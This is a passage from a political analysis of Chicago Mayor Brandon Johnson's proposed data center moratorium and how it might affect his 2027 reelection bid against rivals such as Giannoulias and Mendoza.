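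The moratorium would help Johnson most in a runoff against someone who defends the industry. Mendoza would be a better opponent for him than Giannoulias in that one respect, and he would probably use her criticism of the backlash in his ads. But even if most Chicago voters preferred his position on data centers to hers, they could still prefer her as mayor.

### How central data centers are to the campaign

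Johnson hasn't built his campaign around data centers. In mid-October, three weeks after he introduced the moratorium, the home page of his campaign website, Brandon Johnson for Mayor of Chicago, didn't mention them. Its slogan is "Building the Safest, Most Affordable City," and its four issue headings are safe neighborhoods, strong schools, an affordable Chicago and thriving communities. The affordability heading leads to his record on housing, though electricity bills would have fit there too.

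The page promotes what Johnson has already done, including $2 billion invested in schools, parks and libraries, and paid leave for 1.4 million workers. The moratorium doesn't belong on that list while it is stuck in the Rules Committee, but he might well add it if the council passed it. He also has time to say more about data centers in debates and advertising before February 23, though his campaign clearly thought other subjects would introduce him better.

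Crime is likely to matter more to voters than data centers. In the December 2022 poll, crime ranked far above every other issue, which helps explain why, two months later, Vallas finished first after promising more police officers. Crime may weigh less now, because murders in Chicago fell sharply in 2025, and Johnson's slogan suggests he is happy to talk about it. But a rival who thinks the city is still unsafe can raise crime in every neighborhood, including those far from any data center.

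Taxes are a harder issue for him. The city still has a large budget gap, and the council has already rejected one property tax increase he wanted. A pause on data centers would barely change the city's finances, so it shouldn't hurt him much here, but it gives him nothing to offer homeowners worried about their tax bills. Schools divide voters more evenly. His background in the teachers union wins him loyal supporters but also leads some people to vote for anyone else.

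Immigration enforcement probably helps Johnson more than data centers do. Federal agents carried out large immigration raids in Chicago in the fall of 2025, and he became one of the Trump administration's most visible opponents. Miller attributed Johnson's better favorability in April to the president. Delia Ramirez, a progressive member of Congress, and other Latino progressives from the Northwest Side endorsed him on December 4, according to Focal News.

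Johnson can also present a pause on data centers as another way of standing up to Trump, who has scorned communities that refuse them. In a heavily Democratic city, Trump may be a more useful opponent on this issue than anyone on the mayoral ballot. But opposing him does little to distinguish Johnson from Giannoulias or Quigley, who are also Democrats.

### Was the moratorium a political bet?

Talking Points Memo's headline calls the moratorium a bet on opposition to data centers, though Johnson hasn't described it that way. The article cites the timing, soon after his campaign launch, and the anger over data centers that was reaching a peak in the midterms. The moratorium is also a simple promise that voters can understand without knowing what a planned development is.

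Johnson may, however, have taken up data centers before he had decided to run again. He first asked for a moratorium in August, soon after the city's working group reported. Later that month, Dick Simpson, a political scientist and former council member, thought the mayor was "somewhat genuinely undecided" about running, as FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago race for mayor 2027* reported. Simpson was guessing from the outside.

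The launch and the website also suggest that Johnson isn't relying heavily on the issue, since he would presumably mention data centers on his home page if he expected them to win him the election. More likely, he thought the pause was reasonable policy that would please some of his supporters, with little downside. The unions most likely to object were probably never going to be the core of his support, and the city's budget would lose very little in the first year.

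### How the issue could help

Johnson may need volunteers more than he needs the votes of people who care only about data centers. His petition troubles suggest a campaign short of careful, experienced help. Focal News reported that Emma Tai, who helped run his successful petition drive for 2023, was less involved this time. Environmental activists are used to knocking on doors and bringing neighbors to meetings. If the moratorium persuaded a few hundred of them to work for Johnson, they could also turn out supporters who care about other issues, such as crime and schools. The gain might then be larger than polls about data centers would suggest.

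Johnson has made that harder by supporting the quantum campus on the Southeast Side. The activists with the most experience fighting a large project there booed him in August, and a pause is unlikely to win them back because it probably wouldn't stop the campus. Others, such as people worried about conversions near their homes downtown, have fewer grievances with him, but they may prefer Conway's approach.

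A deal with the council could help him more. Conway already agrees that data centers do harm, and his review requirement would work well with a shorter or narrower pause. If they combined their proposals and the council passed the result in January, Johnson would have a law to show voters and an answer to the charge that he can't work with the council. That would appeal to people who have no strong opinion about data centers but are tired of the fighting at City Hall.

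Johnson could use the construction unions to draw a contrast with a rival who depends on their money or endorsement. That rival would have to choose between the unions and a popular position, or try to avoid the question. But Johnson prefers fights between workers and corporations, and in this one some workers, including electricians who want to build data centers, would side with the corporations. Many of those electricians vote in Chicago.

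### How it could fail

The issue would help Johnson least if the other candidates agreed with him. If Giannoulias promised strong rules for data centers, voters who care about the issue could choose him without compromising on it. Johnson can say he proposed a halt first, but others can claim to be faster or tougher. An early CBS News report on his ordinance, *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson seeking data center moratorium*, presented it alongside Conway's push for immediate regulation.

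A stalled ordinance could also hurt Johnson. He can blame "corporate-aligned" council members for the delay, which suits a campaign against the wealthy. But the moratorium would be part of his campaign, and voters who already consider him ineffective may see it as another promise he couldn't keep.

The election's timing also hurts him. Chicagoans tend to complain about electricity in summer, when they run their air conditioners and PJM's new capacity prices take effect. The next price change comes in June 2027, two months after the runoff. In February, households are more likely to worry about the gas bill for heating, which a pause on data centers won't reduce.

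The midterms provided little evidence that ads about data centers win votes, so they would be a risky use of Johnson's small budget, especially before he knows whether his main opponent disagrees with him on the issue. He has a reasonable chance of reaching the runoff without it, because the opposition is divided. To win the runoff, he would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of people to give him another term, and most of them will be focused on other issues.
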